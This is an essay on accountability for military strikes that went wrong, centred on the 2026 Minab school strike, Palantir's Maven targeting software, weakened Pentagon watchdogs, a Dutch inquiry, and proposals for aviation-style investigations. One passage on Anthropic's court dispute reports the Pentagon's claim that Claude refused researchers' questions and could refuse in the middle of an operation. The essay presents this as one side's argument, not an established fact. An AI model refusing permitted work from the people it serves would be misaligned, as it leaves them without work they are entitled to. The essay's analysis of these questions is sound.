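No learned model chose either target, and investigators could question everyone involved. Yet outsiders did not learn who had made most of the decisions, and no court judged any of those decisions. The causes were secrecy, an armed force that investigated itself, and a criminal law that requires intent, and making every targeting model perfectly explainable would remove none of them.

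Unlike a classifier, the gunship's crew could explain to investigators that they had picked that building because it seemed to match a description.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. According to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers.

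Some of the facts no longer depend on anonymous officials. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, but commercial satellite images show that it was walled off and had separate entrances by 2017, and that there were play markings on the ground in 2018. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has confirmed that AI systems helped his staff process information, but insists that people decided what to attack and when (The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*).

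The Pentagon's own investigation began in March. Its findings are public only because officials involved in it talked to Bloomberg without giving their names. They described an accumulation of small failures:

- American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In 2019 an analyst had noticed the changes there and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
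- The administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike shortened the time for checking targets. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. With the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir makes, they did much of that work in minutes.
- Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why.
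- Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded the same about a second American attack that day, in Lamerd, where 22 people died. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* points out that the report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman answered that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Neither country has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could hear the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred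 it. The United States could veto a referral.

No public evidence supports the claim that an AI system chose the school by itself. The wrong label came from an old database entry, and The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting describes AI as part of a human process. It is also unclear how much "over-reliance on AI" contributed. The officials who use the phrase belong to the institution under investigation, and some of their colleagues may prefer to blame the software. Palantir says there is no evidence that its product was at fault.

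Armies can also bomb the wrong building because of a bad database when no AI is involved. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers used outdated maps and databases that placed the embassy elsewhere in the city. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
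| Deaths | 42 | 10 | More than 150 |
| Central error | The crew mistook a hospital for another building | Analysts mistook an aid worker for a bomber | A database listed a school as a military site |
| Who investigated | The US military | The US military | The US military and a UN mission |
| What the US military released | A long redacted report, after seven months | A spoken summary, then some records after a lawsuit | No report by mid-October |
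| Penalties | 16 people, none of them in a criminal court | None | None reported by mid-October |

At Minab, Maven seems to have also left analysts with the false belief that something had already checked the target. In Kunduz, the crew at least knew that they did not have the list of protected sites. An analyst who assumes that the software would have warned her has no reason to look for a warning in another system. If the officials' account is right, nobody ordered that check or decided to skip it, so it is very hard to say who failed to do it. An inquiry could still ask who trained the analysts to use Maven and what the trainers told them about its limits.

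The officials acknowledge that a review by the civilian-harm staff might not have caught the error. Such a review had also become difficult, because Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would have taken one person 50 ten-hour days, and ten people five.

### The American watchdogs

Congress has the strongest formal powers over the Pentagon, because it controls its funding and can summon witnesses. It has had little success over Minab. Cooper promised transparency in May, but in October Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not come out until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A week earlier, more than 70 Democratic legislators had written to Hegseth with questions about civilian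 deaths. The Republican Thomas Massie had introduced a resolution to impeach him, partly over the school.

The defence bill for the 2027 financial year may force the Pentagon to hand over its report on the Minab strike. The House Armed Services Committee's version would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the final report to submit it to the committee. The Senate's draft would also require the release of the report, along with other investigations into civilian harm. The House deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when a report is complete. Officials said in September that the investigation had been "all but complete" for several months, but the Pentagon's formal position in October was that it was still going on. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid. A report that goes only to a committee may also stay secret.

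Courts do even less. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by relatives of two Yemenis killed in an American drone strike, because it considered such decisions up to the other branches of government. One of the judges, Janice Rogers Brown, agreed that precedent required the dismissal but complained that congressional oversight was "a joke—and a bad one at that".

That leaves the watchdogs inside the Pentagon, several of which have lost staff or independence since the beginning of 2025.

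The inspector general audits the Defense Department and investigates misconduct. In January 2025 President Trump fired the department's inspector general and more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. A federal judge later ruled that the firings were illegal but did not reinstate anyone. The defense secretary can also stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect national security, though he must tell Congress why. The office can still publicly criticise the secretary, as it did in December 2025, when it faulted Pete Hegseth for sending details of a planned attack over a commercial messaging app.

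The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 and give up its contractors, arguing that it duplicated other work and that the cut would save $300 million a year. But an independent tester is meant to duplicate some work, and opaque models need more testing than older weapons.

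The Biden administration built up the civilian-harm staff after the Kabul strike. Hegseth dismantled most of it, and several teams together lost about 90 per cent of their people, leaving fewer than 20. In a resolution that DeCamp quotes, Massie also says that Hegseth removed the senior military lawyers responsible for independent legal oversight. In October, Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm, which suggests some continuing interest but is no substitute for reviewing targets.

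The Pentagon can be secretive about American deaths as well as foreign ones. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, and their families had trouble getting answers. Associated Press obtained the Army's report in December, and The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes it as nearly 400 pages long, with more than 50 of them completely blank. The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent the deaths, which conflicts with sworn statements by some soldiers in the same report. The readable parts recommend no discipline. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that several relatives left their briefings frustrated, and that a surviving officer has asked Congress for an independent investigation. The families' difficulty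 in getting an explanation doesn't come from an opaque model, since the dispute is over where commanders put the soldiers and how well they protected them.

### How long it took the Dutch parliament

The truth can come out slowly even in a country with a stronger tradition of parliamentary inquiry, such as the Netherlands. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. The defence minister told parliament that she knew of no civilian deaths from Dutch attacks. The Dutch public learned of the country's role from journalists in October 2019.

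Parliament then pressed for an outside commission, which the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager led. Her report, published in January 2025, criticised ministers for giving parliament wrong or incomplete information. It also criticised the armed forces for relying too heavily on American intelligence about the target. Soon afterwards the ministry found video of the attack that it had told the commission no longer existed.

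No American investigation of Minab has so far been as independent as this inquiry. The UN mission was as independent, but it had no access to the Pentagon's records. This inquiry, however, took almost ten years and depended on reporters to start it. It also showed that when one ally supplies the intelligence and another drops the bomb, neither parliament can question everyone involved. The same problem would arise if an army used an ally's targeting model, and that army would probably know less about the model than the Dutch pilots knew about the factory.

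### Suppliers with secrets

Palantir staff with high-level clearances, some of them former senior officers, work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the company's software running. Palantir can therefore know more about how analysts use Maven than most members of Congress do. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the information in Maven, but that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract. To judge whether the analysts' trust was foolish or Palantir had encouraged it, outsiders would need the contract, the training materials and a record of what the analysts saw on their screens.

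After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a new function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some, according to a person familiar with the work. The check the analysts had imagined was therefore technically possible, which raises the question of whether anyone had asked for it before February. If someone had, and the Pentagon had decided not to pay for it, the official responsible would have serious questions to answer.

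A supplier can also use its position to limit what the government does. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards, which prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", and this refusal led to two court cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeal court's opinion, gives the sequence of events. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, one day before the war began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department then ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

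The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. It told the court that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). If a model refused to cooperate during combat, people might die. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) similarly defends the Pentagon, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business but should not reserve control over lawful military uses of essential software. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human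 involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

Anthropic replies that the government used a law against sabotage to punish the company for a contract dispute and its public statements. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns in its latest petition that the Pentagon's reading of the law would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The company also says Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

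Each side has won once, because the government relied on two statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's justification that "the record is slim". The court held that the first statute covers only sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out.

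On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision under the second statute by two votes to one. That statute refers to the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, and the majority decided that this requires no hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the judges thought Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. They agreed that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure but considered the error harmless. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required malicious intent.

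Both rulings stood in late November 2026. The California injunction blocks the broader measures against Anthropic, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

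The Pentagon's argument about opacity could also be used to question its own decisions. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If unpredictability justifies excluding a supplier, it also justifies asking who accepted the risk when the Pentagon uses another company's model to help choose targets.

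The case also put the contract terms, the deadlines and some of the model's refusals on the public record, because Anthropic had the money and the legal standing to sue. Official documents have given the public more information about this contract than about the attack on the school.

Still, a supplier cannot reliably protect the public interest. Anthropic's clause would not have protected the school even if it had applied to every program in use that day, because people approved the target. A company can also change its terms, and the government can buy from a competitor that has no such terms.

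### Investigators modelled on civil aviation

A more direct remedy would be investigation by people who work for neither the army nor the supplier. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* proposes independent investigations of incidents, with binding rights of access, modelled on the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation sets the rules for investigating airliner crashes. The country where the crash happens must open an investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders. Investigators should publish a final report, if possible within a year. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and Annex 13 explicitly excludes blame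 and liability. It also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, so that pilots will talk freely.

For an attack like the one on Minab, the equivalent would be a team with the right to see the target file, the software version, the logs and the supplier's test results, and to interview the analysts. Such a team could have found out why the analysts expected Maven to warn them and alerted every other unit that expected the same.

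The ban on blame is harder to transfer. Families would get an explanation but nobody would face consequences, and accountability requires both. The US Air Force partly solves this problem for its own crashes by using two boards. One takes testimony in confidence and uses it only for safety, while the other collects evidence separately and writes a public report. An inquiry into a strike could be divided in the same way. Both teams could see the logs, but only the safety team could see the confidential interviews.

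Getting access to evidence is the bigger obstacle. The Chicago Convention doesn't apply to military aircraft, and even its rules for investigating airliner crashes work badly when an army is responsible. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran led the investigation because the crash happened there. It blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without permission. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, complained that this did not explain why those errors had happened. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. Dutch investigators established the type of missile without Russia's help, and a Dutch court later convicted three men, but prosecutors never had enough evidence to identify the crew that fired.

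The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, created by Additional Protocol I, can already investigate serious violations of the laws of war if the states concerned consent. MSF asked it to investigate the attack on its hospital in Kunduz, and the commission offered its services, but the United States and Afghanistan did not agree. The commission has rarely carried out an investigation.

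Governments have understandable reasons to refuse outside investigations. A detailed account of why a classifier mistakes drilling rigs for missile launchers would help an enemy disguise a launcher. An admission of carelessness could be used as evidence in a war-crimes case. Airlines and their governments tolerate outside investigators because the airlines all fly similar aircraft and want passengers to trust them, but a state at war gains nothing when its enemy's weapons become more reliable against military targets. It may also suspect that the enemy will hide its own failures.

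Outsiders could try to draw conclusions from a refusal. Suppose that serious carelessness caused half of all suspicious strikes. If careless armies refused to admit investigators 80 per cent of the time and careful ones 20 per cent, the chance that a refusal concealed carelessness would be

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

But if nearly every army refuses in order to protect its secrets, with rates of 95 and 90 per cent, the chance is

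0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

In the second case, outsiders learn almost nothing from a refusal. A government that cites secrecy therefore benefits when others do the same, and each state that opens its records makes the next refusal look more suspicious.

Pressure from an allied government can sometimes get an outside investigator access, but few bereaved families have a government with that much influence. In April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one of them Australian. Australia appointed Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal, to examine Israel's response. Israel let him question senior officers and watch the drone footage. He concluded that the army had not knowingly attacked aid workers but had made serious errors, and Australia published much of what he found.

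A legislature could do more to investigate strikes by its own forces, since it needs no other state's consent. It could set up a permanent board of investigators with security clearances, give them the right to demand records from the armed force and its suppliers, and require an unclassified summary within a year of any strike that killed civilians. Secrets about a weapon's weaknesses could go into a classified annex. The summary could usually include which offices approved the target and when, since that information would rarely help an enemy.
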